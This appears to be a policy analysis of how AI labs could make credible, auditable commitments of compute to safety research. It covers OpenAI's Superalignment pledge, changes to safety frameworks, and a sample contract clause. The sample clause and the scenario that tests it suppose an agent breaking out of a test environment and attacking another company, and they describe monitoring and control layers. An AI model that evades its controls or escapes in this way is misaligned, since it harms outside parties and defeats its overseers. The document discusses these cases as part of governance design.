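A commitment is credible if a lab cannot break it, or if breaking it would be visible and would harm the lab. Good intentions are not enough, because executives who fully intend to move chips to safety research when they make a promise may still have strong reasons to break it two years later.

### Promising now and paying later

The economists Finn Kydland and Edward Prescott explained the problem in *Rules Rather than Discretion* (1977). One of their examples is a government that wants nobody to live on a flood plain and announces that it will not build flood defences there. If people build houses there anyway, protecting them becomes the government's best choice, so it builds the defences. People expect this and ignore the announcement. The government may be sincere when it makes the announcement, but its incentives change once the houses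 exist.

A lab's incentives can change in the same way. Suppose a lab promises to give safety research 100,000 chips for a year, starting in two years. It thinks the research is worth $2.50 per chip-hour to the company, while other uses are worth $2, so today it would keep the promise. When the promise falls due, compute is scarcer, a rival is about to release a better model, and other uses are worth $5. Breaking the promise would now gain the lab $2.50 on each of 876 million chip-hours, or about $2.2 billion.

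A lab that cares only about its own gains and losses will keep the promise if

p × L > G

Here G is what the lab gains by breaking the promise, p is the chance that outsiders establish that it did, and L is what the lab loses if they do. If G is $2.2 billion and p is 50 percent, L has to be more than $4.4 billion for the promise to be credible. If outsiders can't see how the lab uses its chips, p is close to zero and hardly any penalty is large enough.

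Thomas Schelling argued in *The Strategy of Conflict* (1960) that people can sometimes gain by giving up options. An army that burns the bridge behind it cannot retreat, so its enemy has to take its threat to fight seriously. A lab could similarly make its promise credible by handing control of some chips to an organization that will not give them back. If the lab's managers can reassign the chips within hours, outsiders have no such assurance that it will keep its promise.

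In a 1983 article, Oliver Williamson proposed that a firm post a "hostage", something valuable that it loses if it breaks its promise. The lab in the example could deposit $5 billion with a third party. Williamson added that a good hostage is worth much more to the firm that gives it than to whoever holds it, because a holder who wants to keep it has a reason to invent a breach. A rival lab would therefore be a bad choice to hold the deposit. Wartime governments dealt with a similar lack of trust by paying for factories in advance, so firms did not have to rely on a promise of future orders.

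### OpenAI's 20 percent pledge

The best-known promise of safety compute had no bond of this kind. On 5 July 2023, OpenAI's *Introducing Superalignment* announced a new team under chief scientist Ilya Sutskever and head of alignment Jan Leike. It aimed to work out, within four years, how to control AI systems much smarter than people. OpenAI promised to devote "20% of the compute we've secured to date" to this problem over those four years.

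Less than a year later, OpenAI had disbanded the team. Kahn (2024), in *OpenAI promised 20% of its computing power*, cited half a dozen people familiar with the team's work, who said that OpenAI reassessed its compute budgets every quarter and that the team's budget never came close to 20 percent. They said researchers could ask for extra chips between budget meetings, but senior managers routinely refused the team's requests. The team did publish some research, including experiments in which a weaker model supervised a stronger one, but one source said the shortage of compute held back its more ambitious ideas.

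Most of the sources said the team's compute shortage worsened after November 2023, when Sutskever and three other OpenAI board members voted to dismiss Altman, the staff rebelled and Altman returned. One said the team had been short of compute from the start. The sources also said that Sutskever was the only team member with enough influence inside the company to secure the team's share. If so, the pledge depended on one executive's standing, and the company in effect decided again each quarter whether to keep it.

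Sutskever and Leike both left in May 2024. Leike wrote publicly that the team had sometimes been "struggling for compute". Holmes reported in *Why OpenAI’s Safety Reorg Might Actually Be a Good Idea* that OpenAI reassigned the remaining staff, about 25 people, and said it had folded them into its wider research arm. Kahn's sources stayed anonymous, partly because under OpenAI's exit agreements former employees could lose their shares if they criticized the company. Altman said OpenAI had never enforced this clause and was changing it, but even unenforced, the clause made a broken promise harder to detect.

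In July 2024 five senators wrote to Altman to ask whether OpenAI would honour the pledge and, if not, what share of its compute went to safety research (Office of Senator Brian Schatz, 2024). OpenAI replied that it would continue to uphold the pledge, NDTV reported. Altman wrote that the 20 percent was for safety efforts "across the entire company".

The dispute returned in April 2026, when the New Yorker published a long investigation of Altman by Ronan Farrow and Andrew Marantz, described in Semafor's *New Yorker investigation raises questions over Sam Altman’s trustworthiness* (2026). Farrow and Marantz put the team's share of compute at 1 to 2 percent, according to daily.dev's summary, *Sam Altman promised billions for AI safety. Here’s what OpenAI actually spent*.

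### How both sides could claim to be right

The pledge did not make clear what the 20 percent was a share of, when OpenAI would provide it, who would receive it, or who would measure it.

Many people left out the words "to date" when they described the pledge. In July 2023, the Center for AI Safety described the new team as having 20 percent of OpenAI's compute. The South China Morning Post, the senators, and Altman in his reply also omitted the words. The difference is large when a company's compute is growing quickly, because a fixed number of chips soon becomes a small share of the total.

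The timing was just as vague. One of Kahn's sources said nobody had told the team whether to expect 20 percent in each of the four years, 5 percent a year, or very little until the last year. The table applies these readings to a lab that starts with 100,000 chips and doubles its total each year.

| Reading of "20 percent" | Chips for safety in years 1, 2, 3 and 4 | Share of all chips in year 1 | Share of all chips in year 4 |
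|---|---|---|---|
| A fifth of current chips, every year | 20,000; 40,000; 80,000; 160,000 | 20 percent | 20 percent |
| A fifth of the original chips, every year | 20,000 each year | 20 percent | 2.5 percent |
| 5 percent of the original chips, every year | 5,000 each year | 5 percent | 0.6 percent |
| Most of it in the last year | 1,000; 1,000; 2,000; 16,000 | 1 percent | 2 percent |

Under the most generous reading, safety research would get 15 times as much compute over the four years as under either of the last two. Under the last reading, the lab could keep its promise in full without ever giving safety research more than 2 percent of its chips. The four years from the announcement end in July 2027, so on that reading OpenAI still has time.

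It is also unclear whether the reported 1 to 2 percent is a share of OpenAI's compute in July 2023 or of a later, larger total. If the later total was twice as large, the team would have had 2 to 4 percent of the July 2023 compute, which is still less than it should have had on any reading of the promise except the last.

The announcement's wording partly supports OpenAI on who would receive the compute. OpenAI linked the 20 percent to the new team in one passage, but in another it said that it expected "many teams to contribute". However, both passages concerned the control of systems much smarter than people. OpenAI described its work on the safety of existing products, such as ChatGPT, as additional to this. Altman's phrase about safety efforts across the company therefore covers much more than the original pledge did, and counting more kinds of work makes 20 percent easier to reach.

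OpenAI also did the counting, and Altman didn't say in his reply how much compute safety research had received. There is strong evidence that the team got far less than it had been led to expect, because Leike complained publicly and two separate investigations support this. Without OpenAI's records, it is impossible to judge whether the company as a whole broke its literal promise.

### Revisions to the labs' safety frameworks

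Most of the labs' other promises are in safety frameworks, which set out the dangers a lab will test for and what it will do if it finds them. Anthropic published the first, its Responsible Scaling Policy, in September 2023, and 11 other companies have adopted similar documents, according to Williams and Freund, in *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*. Anthropic has revised its own many times. The main changes, mostly from the log in Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026), are these:

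| Date | Change |
|---|---|
| September 2023 | First version, with a commitment to pause if safeguards were not ready |
| October 2024 | Full assessments after six months of improvements to a model instead of three; a broader exception if rivals lacked equivalent safeguards |
| March 2025 | End of the commitment to define tests for the next safety level in advance |
| May 2025 | Security standard no longer covers sophisticated insiders |
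| February 2026 | End of the pause commitment; new public safety goals and regular risk reports |
| April 2026 | Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust, a body meant to hold the company to its mission, may request outside review of risk reports and approves the reviewers |
| July 2026 | Complete risk reports go to at least 200 employees, no longer to all staff with regular clearance |

Some of these revisions strengthened outside scrutiny, but the most important one removed the promise that would have required the biggest sacrifice from Anthropic. When it announced this change, Anthropic (2026) said that its tests often could not show whether a model had crossed a danger threshold, that the federal government had done little about AI safety, and that no company could provide the strongest safeguards alone. One executive told TIME that unilateral commitments made no sense "if competitors are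 blazing ahead", and Semafor reported that a board member had written against "tying [ourselves] to the mast". The phrase refers to Ulysses, who had his crew tie him up so that he could not steer towards the Sirens, a standard illustration of Schelling's idea.

Williams and Freund disliked the policy change at first but came to think that an honest statement of what Anthropic would do was better than a promise it would not keep. They report Anthropic's argument that the old policy discouraged it from declaring that a model had crossed a threshold, because doing so could have forced it to pause. They still worry that other companies will weaken their promises without adding the new reports.

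OpenAI had already revised its Preparedness Framework in April 2025 to allow it to adjust its safety requirements if another developer releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards.

Anthropic's chief executive and the officer responsible for the policy propose changes to it, and the board approves them after consulting the trust. Anthropic has to publish a new version by the day it takes effect. This makes a retreat visible, but the company can still retreat whenever its board agrees. The revised safety goals are explicitly "not hard commitments". Williams and Freund suggest that Anthropic could have promised a minimum level of staff or investment for these goals.

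### The White House Accord on Super Intelligence

On 29 September 2026, President Trump and executives from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, xAI and the chipmaker Nvidia signed a short voluntary agreement. Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, lists its four layers of control:

1. Companies monitor their models' abilities and alignment during training and use, and try to stop them from breaking into other systems.
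2. An internal team checks that these controls work and that someone fixes any problems.
3. An independent outside auditor or evaluator assesses the controls.
4. An independent committee of the board receives reports from all of these groups and makes sure that the company fixes what they find.

The companies also agreed to meet regularly to set standards. Trump called the accord "morally binding" (Basu, 2026, *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*), but it created no legal duties. Amodei called it only "a start". Trump was also considering a 10-person board to police AI safety (The Straits Times, 2026, *Trump, AI CEOs sign voluntary safety pact, back data centre expansion*).

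The auditors and board committees could be very useful for enforcing a promise of safety compute, since OpenAI's 2023 pledge had nobody outside management to check it. But the accord doesn't set a required amount, so a lab could satisfy all four layers while giving safety research 1 percent of its chips. Researchers have proposed specific amounts. Gan cites a 2024 paper by Yoshua Bengio and colleagues that called for at least a third of AI research and development budgets to go to safety and ethical use.

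### What a lab could put at stake

A lab that wanted outsiders to believe its promise could bind itself in several ways:

| Bond | Who could enforce it | Who could waive it |
|---|---|---|
| Contract with an outside organization | That organization, through the courts | The same organization, by agreement with the lab |
| Company charter or trust | Directors, trustees and sometimes shareholders | Whoever has the power to amend the document |
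| Statement to investors | Investors and securities regulators | The company, by announcing a new plan |
| Regulation | A regulator or public prosecutor, through the courts | Legislators, or officials who decide not to act |
| Transfer of compute to an outside body | The outside body, which already controls the compute | The outside body, by returning or selling it |

A contract gives someone outside the lab a right to the compute. OpenAI's safety team could not sue its own employer, but a research institute with a contract for the same chips could have. But courts more often award money than order delivery, and the value of research that never happened is very hard to prove. The two sides can agree on a sum in advance, though American and English courts generally won't enforce one that is out of all proportion to the harm. The lab might also decide that paying is cheaper than giving up the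 chips.

A charter or trust can outlast any one executive, but it relies on people who may lack information or support. OpenAI's board used its formal power to dismiss Altman in 2023, but he soon returned and several directors left. Anthropic's trust has less power over changes to the safety policy, because the board only has to consult it. Requiring the trustees' consent to cut safety compute below a set level would give them a veto, though they would still need reliable figures.

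Statements to investors mainly help make those figures reliable. A company that told investors it had spent 20 percent of its compute on safety when the true figure was 2 percent would risk lawsuits and regulatory action. But it could lawfully cut the share to 2 percent if it said so, and many shareholders might be pleased. General statements are weaker still. Basu reports that Anthropic's leaked prospectus warned of "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity", and that Altman said OpenAI would delay its share sale until it could "make confident safety decisions". Neither statement obliged the company that made it to spend anything on safety research.

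Regulation can bind every lab at once, which reduces the fear of falling behind. Its strength depends on the penalty and on who writes the rule. California's SB 53, enacted in 2025, requires large developers to publish a safety framework and follow it, with civil penalties of up to $1 million per violation. The lab in the earlier example would gain about 2,200 times that maximum from a single breach. It could also avoid the penalty by revising its framework first, because the law lets each developer write its own.

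Transferring compute comes closest to an irreversible commitment. If a lab has paid a cloud company in advance for chips that an independent institute controls, it cannot take them back later. OpenAI and Anthropic would probably have to do it this way, or hand over part of a lease, because they rent nearly all of their chips. But much safety research needs access to the newest models, so a lab could hand over every chip it promised and still cripple the work by withholding those models. The lab could instead keep the chips in its own data centre and let the institute decide which safety projects run on them. This would keep the research close to the models, but the lab could then cut the institute off, so the institute would need a contract as well.

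### The case against rigid promises

A promise that a lab can't break is dangerous if it turns out to be the wrong one. Researchers may discover that safety work needs less compute and more skilled people than they expected, or that the compute would be more useful for monitoring agents already in use. A fixed share for safety research would then waste compute. Gan finds that fixing the shares early usually does little harm, but his model doesn't cover this case because it assumes that safety research can use the compute well.

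Anthropic's main objection is that if a careful lab slows down alone, the developers with the weakest safeguards will set the pace, and the careful lab will lose its ability to do useful safety research. This is a serious argument against an open-ended pause, but a weaker one against a promise to redirect compute. Under Gan's assumptions, raising safety's share of a lab's research compute from 6 to 25 percent would delay the end of the takeoff period by only about 1.3 months. A lab could still lose its lead in a close race, but it would not drop out.

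A lab can also make its promise depend on what rivals do. AI Lab Watch, a project that tracks labs' promises, recommends this for steps that are burdensome and ineffective for one lab to take alone. The lab would commit to act if assured that all other frontier labs would do the same, and would explain what counts as assurance. If the two carmakers in the earlier example had made conditional promises, neither would have had to fear converting alone.

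Anthropic's current policy makes two conditional promises to delay. If Anthropic has clear evidence that it is well ahead in developing a highly capable model, it will delay as needed until it can make a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained, or until it no longer believes it has a significant lead. If it has strong evidence that all competitors with such models can make that argument, it will delay as needed to match their safeguards. Neither promise applies in a close race where at least one competitor is careless, which is the case that worries Anthropic most. Anthropic says it would strongly consider pausing in cases the promises don't cover. It also decides for itself whether the evidence meets either condition.

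A lab could cover that case with a smaller, unconditional promise. It might guarantee 10 percent of its research compute to safety whatever its rivals do, and 25 percent if they match it. If safety's share started at 6 percent, raising it to 10 percent would slow the lab's capability research by about 2 percent under Gan's square-root assumption.

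## Writing a commitment that can be triggered and checked

A lab that promises 10 percent of its research compute to safety, or 25 percent if its rivals do the same, has settled little more than the amount. A promise that outsiders can check needs eight terms, and a missing one makes it slow or empty:

| Term | What can happen without it |
|---|---|
| Trigger | Managers argue about whether the danger is serious enough while the work waits |
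| Amount | Any increase, however small, keeps the promise |
| Denominator | A fixed number of chips becomes a tiny share as the lab grows |
| Deadline | The lab leaves most of the work to the last year |
| Definition of safety research | The lab relabels work it was already doing |
| Auditor | Nobody outside the lab can tell whether it kept the promise |
| Penalty | Breaking the promise costs the lab only some embarrassment |
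| End date | The lab refuses to sign, or decides for itself when the promise has lapsed |

The denominator causes the least obvious problems. In Dean and Larsen's example, a lab uses 64 percent of its compute for capability research and 4 percent for research that does not advance capabilities, so research takes 68 percent in total. If this lab promised safety "25 percent", it could mean 25 percent of all its compute or 25 percent of its research compute, which is only 17 percent of the total.

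If the promise refers to research compute, the lab could even keep it without giving safety research any more chips. It could cut capability research from 64 to 12 percent of its compute and use the difference to serve customers. Safety research's 4 percent would then be a quarter of the 16 percent used for research. This would slow capability research a great deal. The lab can rule out keeping the promise this way by also promising safety research a minimum number of chips.

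Chips and people need separate deadlines. A six-month deadline for both would let a lab wait five months before moving chips that it could have moved in a day, while a one-week deadline would be impossible to meet for staff. Deutscher (2026), in *Dario Amodei outlines AI policy suggestions, Anthropic’s internal safety efforts*, reports that Anthropic plans to reassign more than 100 additional engineers to its safety team. To check a plan like this, outsiders need to know how many engineers the team has now, when the additional ones will join and how long they will stay.

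Returning all the compute to capability research at once can also cause trouble. Lifland (2026), in *Verified Compute Allocation Disclosures as a Foundational Governance Tool*, warns that a lab that only delays training runs keeps improving its methods in the meantime, so capabilities may jump when training resumes and the lab can use all of those improvements at once. Returning the compute in stages would probably soften the jump.

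### Three proposals from 2026

Several groups proposed terms for moving compute in the second half of 2026. The AI Futures Project suggested minimum shares of compute that the US government could enforce. The Institute for Progress, an American think tank, proposed an "if-then" rule for moving resources once AI research passes a risk threshold. In *We need commitments for 25% compute for safety by 205 ECI points*, a post on the web forum LessWrong, ptd (2026) asked for a promise tied to a benchmark score.

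| Proposal | Trigger | What moves | Main objection |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI Futures Project | AI fully automates software engineering | At least 70 percent of all compute to outside customers and 25 percent to published safety research | It gains most of its time early, when models are less dangerous |
| IFP | Risk thresholds, still to be set | Compute and staff to safety, resilience or wider use of AI, in no fixed amount | It commits nobody to anything |
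| ptd | A score of 205 on the Epoch Capabilities Index | 25 percent of compute to safety, rising later | It comes too late |

The AI Futures Project's proposed split would leave 5 percent of compute for capability research, so safety would get 83 percent of all research compute. The split would take effect once a company would rather lose all its human software engineers than its AI. No company is likely to face that choice, so an auditor could not directly observe when that point arrives. The group warns that more dangerous milestones may have passed by the time everyone agrees this one has been reached.

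The group would prefer, in principle, to limit risk directly. Outside assessors would estimate each company's chance of causing an existential catastrophe, and the government might require that chance to stay below 1 percent a month. A company with good evidence of safety could then go faster. But the group admits that this depends on the assessors' judgement, which companies would try to influence and a hostile government could abuse. Compute shares are a cruder measure of danger, but auditors can check them much more easily.

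IFP wants the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, the US Commerce Department's AI testing body, to write guidelines. The guidelines would set the thresholds, suggest how to divide resources between capabilities and safety, and include plans for moving researchers and compute without ruining the companies. Passing a threshold would only trigger "consideration" of a move. IFP says it is not asking labs or the government to commit to any guidelines yet, and it expects most of the benefit to come from the planning itself. Planning would help, but American officers also wrote a nonbinding mobilization plan in the 1930s, and Roosevelt shelved it.

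The Epoch Capabilities Index combines many benchmarks into a single score, which makes ptd's trigger the easiest of the three to observe. The number 205 comes from a rough comparison with the Chernobyl nuclear disaster, which cost about $700 billion. ptd estimates that the worst AI attack so far, a 2026 hack of the cryptocurrency exchange Binance, cost $3 billion to $6 billion when the strongest public model scored 169. ptd assumes that danger doubles with every five points, so the 36 points from 169 to 205 would be 7.2 doublings, or about 147 times the danger. Multiplying the cost of the hack by 147 gives $440 billion to $880 billion.

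ptd calls the doubling rule heavily simplified. The 25 percent has a weak basis too. It comes from the share of a nuclear plant's capital cost that goes to safety, which is a better guide to spending on safeguards than on research.

The timing is a more serious problem. The AI Futures Project's model puts AI that outperforms top human experts in virtually every field at about 210 on the index. If the index rose by 15 points a year, a lab would have four months between the trigger and that level, and by then the transferred researchers would only just have become useful. ptd concedes the proposal is not enough, but thinks companies might accept it and that it would set a precedent for stronger measures.

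OpenAI and Anthropic have also endorsed capability thresholds. OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*, published on 30 November, calls for limits on how capable superintelligence becomes relative to people. Deutscher reports that OpenAI wants labs to demonstrate sufficient safeguards before they pass each threshold, and that Amodei wants the government to block models that reach a threshold without matching improvements in safety and security. These rules determine whether a lab may continue, but they do not require it to give safety research a set amount of compute.

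The same is true of the main alternative, which makes labs wait before they use new models in capability research. The AI Futures Project suggests a wait of about nine months, compared with the 14 days Anthropic is trying. In the later *Comparing AI R&D compute caps and deployment lags*, elifland and romeo (2026) judge a limit on capability compute to be about as good as such a wait, or slightly better. They would ideally use both, because a limit slows research immediately and a wait has more effect in the long term.

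### Safety research, capability research and publication

Gan found that fixing compute shares in advance does little harm unless safety work also advances capabilities, so the definition of safety research matters a great deal. Westover and Sheffield (2026), in *How should we define “capabilities activities” for the purpose of pacing?*, want a definition that companies can't get around by redescribing their projects and that reasonable experts would mostly apply the same way. They point out that counting everything a lab does as capability research would pass both tests, but the lab would then have no reason to use its remaining compute for safety.

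Their compromise is to count doubtful cases as capability research and to ignore activities that use very little compute. This makes sense for a limit on capability research, where the worst mistake is missing work that speeds up progress. It works less well for a minimum share of safety research, because a lab would get no credit for safety work that also makes its models more useful.

The AI Futures Project would avoid most of these judgements by requiring labs to publish the work. An auditor would then mainly check that the results and code were public. A lab could still use the compute for capability research, but it would pay the whole cost of research that its competitors could also use.

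Suppose a project costs $10 million and produces a better training method. The method is worth $30 million to the lab if kept secret, but only $4 million once every rival has it. The lab would lose $6 million if it used its published compute for this project. A safety project that costs the same and reduces a danger the lab also faces may be worth $12 million to it whether or not rivals can read the results, so the lab would still do it.

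This rule may lead labs to keep their most relevant work out of published projects. A method for detecting deception is most useful if researchers have tested it on the lab's newest model, with the code the lab actually uses. Publishing that test could reveal how the model works, so the lab might publish results from an older or simplified model instead. Nobody would then know whether the results applied to the newest one.

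The group suggests letting labs withhold some code, such as code that would reveal a model's architecture. Auditors would see the full records and could approve further redactions, but would make sure the lab published any advance in capabilities. The minimum would start at about 5 percent, low enough to do little harm if labs spent all of it on capabilities, and rise to perhaps 25 percent once the rules worked. The group also sees a competitive alternative in which labs keep the work private and auditors estimate how much the lab would gain from any capability advances the work produced. That would protect the most relevant research but bring back the difficult judgements.

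### Dean and Larsen's accounting scheme

Whatever definition a lab uses, someone has to count the chips. Dean and Larsen published a detailed method on 17 November 2026:

1. The lab logs every job on its chips. Each entry records the chip-hours, the type of chip, who ran the job and what code or model it used. If an AI agent started the job, the log identifies the agent.
2. The lab converts its different chips into a common unit, such as H100 equivalents. AI systems and staff then sort the jobs, counting anything that helps capabilities as capability research, and estimate how much compute was idle.
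3. The lab publishes the totals, for example every two weeks, along with its method and an estimate of the error. It also describes perhaps 30 projects that it did not count as capability research, chosen at random in proportion to the compute they used.
4. An outside auditor checks the disclosure.

Their example shows how a lab's disclosure might change if it slowed its capability research:

| Use of compute | Before, percent | After, percent |
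|---|---|---|
| Serving customers | 19 | 51 |
| Customer use that feeds back into training | 2 | 1 |
| Screening for misuse | 4 | 11 |
| Capability research | 64 | 19 |
| Research that does not advance capabilities | 4 | 11 |
| Idle | 7 | 7 |

The share of compute used for capability research and the customer use that feeds into it falls by 46 percentage points. Of these, 32 go to customers, 7 to screening and 7 to other research. So even a drastic limit on capability research may give safety researchers only a small part of the freed compute, unless the lab also promises them a minimum.

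Checking a random sample of projects takes little effort and is fairly strong evidence. If 10 percent of the compute a lab reports as non-capability research is actually capability research, and readers would recognize it from the descriptions, they have a 96 percent chance of finding at least one case in a sample of 30 projects. If only 2 percent is mislabelled, the chance is 45 percent for one report but 97 percent over six reports, or about three months. Misleading descriptions would lower these chances, so the auditor needs the underlying logs.

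Dean and Larsen do not think their basic method could withstand a lab determined to get around it, but they argue that extra auditing measures could keep the error to about 6 percent. If that means 6 percentage points of the lab's total compute, a lab that reported using 20 percent for capabilities might really be using 26 percent. Under Gan's square-root assumption, its capability research would then be 14 percent faster than it would be at the reported share. Its reported 11 percent for other research could be as low as 5 percent. If the error is instead 6 percent of each reported figure, it hardly matters. Dean and Larsen published the scheme quickly and say they are not very confident in any particular detail.

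An auditor also has to look beyond the logs. Lifland explains that auditors must check both that the lab uses the compute they can see as it claims and that it has no compute they can't see. IFP thinks the threat of legal action may be enough to enforce limits within the United States today. Agreements between countries would currently require intrusive inspections, because the technology for remote checks is immature and barely 50 people worldwide are working on it.

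Anthropic plans to have its embedded outside evaluators monitor figures such as its compute allocation. So far, it has published an estimate of the compute it allocates to safety for only one week. Labs should probably start reporting regularly well before any commitment is triggered, since even the wartime Controlled Materials Plan became compulsory only eight months after it was announced.

### A sample clause

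The following clause is for an imaginary lab with one million H100 equivalents, half of them used for research. All the numbers are illustrative.

| Term | Sample wording |
|---|---|
| Amount | The lab gives safety research at least 10 percent of its research compute in every two-week period, and 25 percent after a trigger. |
| Denominator | Research compute means all compute the lab owns or rents, except what serves customers, monitors models or stands idle. Safety research never gets less than 50,000 H100 equivalents, or 125,000 after a trigger. |
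| Trigger | (a) A model belonging to the lab evades its controls or attacks an outside system without instructions to do so; (b) any of the lab's models, released or internal, scores 190 on the Epoch Capabilities Index; or (c) all other frontier labs accept the same terms. The auditor decides within 72 hours of a report from anyone at the lab. If it does not, the trigger takes effect. |
| Deadline | Safety research gets 15 percent within 7 days of the trigger taking effect and 25 percent within 90 days. |
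| Definition | Safety research is work on preventing serious harm from AI whose results and code the lab publishes within 60 days, apart from redactions the auditor approves. Up to a fifth of the required amount may be unpublished work that the auditor accepts as safety research. Disputed work does not count until the auditor rules, within 14 days. |
| Auditor | An outside body with access to all logs and chip inventories serves a fixed four-year term and reports every two weeks. If it gives a range for the safety share, the lower end counts. |
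| Penalty | For every missing chip-hour, an independent safety institute receives two from a prepaid reserve of 35 million, which the lab refills within 30 days. |
| End date | The 10 percent minimum runs until the end of 2029. An increase lasts at least six months. It then ends in stages over 90 days, once the auditor finds that the lab has contained the danger. |
| Rehearsal | Twice a year, before any trigger, the lab raises the safety share to 15 percent for a week. The auditor publishes how long each step took. |

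The commitment uses the lower end of the auditor's range because the lab would otherwise benefit from poor records. If the auditor can only measure the safety share to within two percentage points, the lab has to aim for 12 percent to be sure of meeting the 10 percent minimum. Better records would let it aim closer to 10 percent.

The penalty is set in chip-hours so that its dollar value rises when compute becomes more valuable. In the earlier example of a broken promise, the lab gained $2.50 on each chip-hour it withheld, at a time when other uses were worth $5. Losing two chip-hours for each one withheld would cost it $10, so the lab would lose money on average by breaking the promise if the chance of detection were above 25 percent. The reserve can cover a shortfall of 50,000 chips for two weeks.

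The proposal to rehearse is inferred from the wartime record, and no lab has tested it. Car companies converted quickly in 1942 largely because they had prepared. It is less clear how much the Army's trial orders of 1938 to 1940 helped. But two rehearsals a year would use only 8.4 million extra chip-hours, about 0.2 percent of this lab's research compute, and the chips would be doing safety research. The AI Futures Project separately recommends trying out a safety minimum of 5 to 20 percent now, partly to work out the rules on publication.

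### Testing the clause

Suppose first that one of the lab's agents breaks out of a test environment and attacks another company. An employee reports it, and the auditor confirms the trigger on the third day. The lab then has to increase the chips used for safety research from 50,000 to 75,000 by day 10 and to 125,000 by day 93. The increase to 75,000 is realistic only if the lab already has approved projects waiting, and the rehearsals should show whether it does.

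The clause doesn't account for a pause that also interrupts safety work, as OpenAI's did in the summer of 2026. The model that escaped may be the one the lab was relying on for that work, and the lab would then have to choose between running a dangerous model and paying the penalty. A better clause would suspend the penalty while the auditor agrees that no safe work is available, as long as the unused chips stand idle or go to outside safety researchers. The lab would then gain nothing by exaggerating the problem.

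Suppose that a rival with no such commitment releases a much better model while the lab is spending 25 percent of its research compute on safety. The clause makes no exception for this, and the lab's managers will want one. But cutting safety research to 15 percent would be a poor trade unless the race is extremely close. Capability research would rise from 75 to 85 percent of research compute, which under the square-root assumption would make it only about 6 percent faster, while safety research would lose 40 percent of its compute.

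The lab can also comply with the clause without taking any chips from capability research. Before the trigger, it was using 450,000 chips for capability research and 50,000 for safety. If it moves 100,000 chips from customers to safety research, customers lose a fifth of their chips, and safety research has 150,000 of the 600,000 research chips, or exactly 25 percent. The clause therefore guarantees more safety research but not slower capability progress. To guarantee slower progress, the lab would have to add a limit on capability research.

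Finally, suppose the lab counts a 20,000-chip project on making models follow instructions more reliably, but the auditor thinks its main effect will be a better product. The lab has already used its allowance for unpublished work. Until the auditor rules, only 105,000 of the lab's chips, or 21 percent of its research compute, count towards the required 125,000. If the auditor rules against the lab and the lab has not replaced the project, it will lose 13.4 million chip-hours from the reserve for two weeks of shortfall.

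The lab could avoid the shortfall by running other safety projects. It could also offer to publish the disputed project's results and code, which would settle most of the dispute if the project had a real safety purpose. But if the project used the lab's newest model, the lab might instead count it as capability research and fill the gap with less relevant work that it was willing to publish. Raising the allowance for unpublished work from a fifth to a half would make this less likely, but would require the auditor to make many more of the judgements that publication was meant to avoid.
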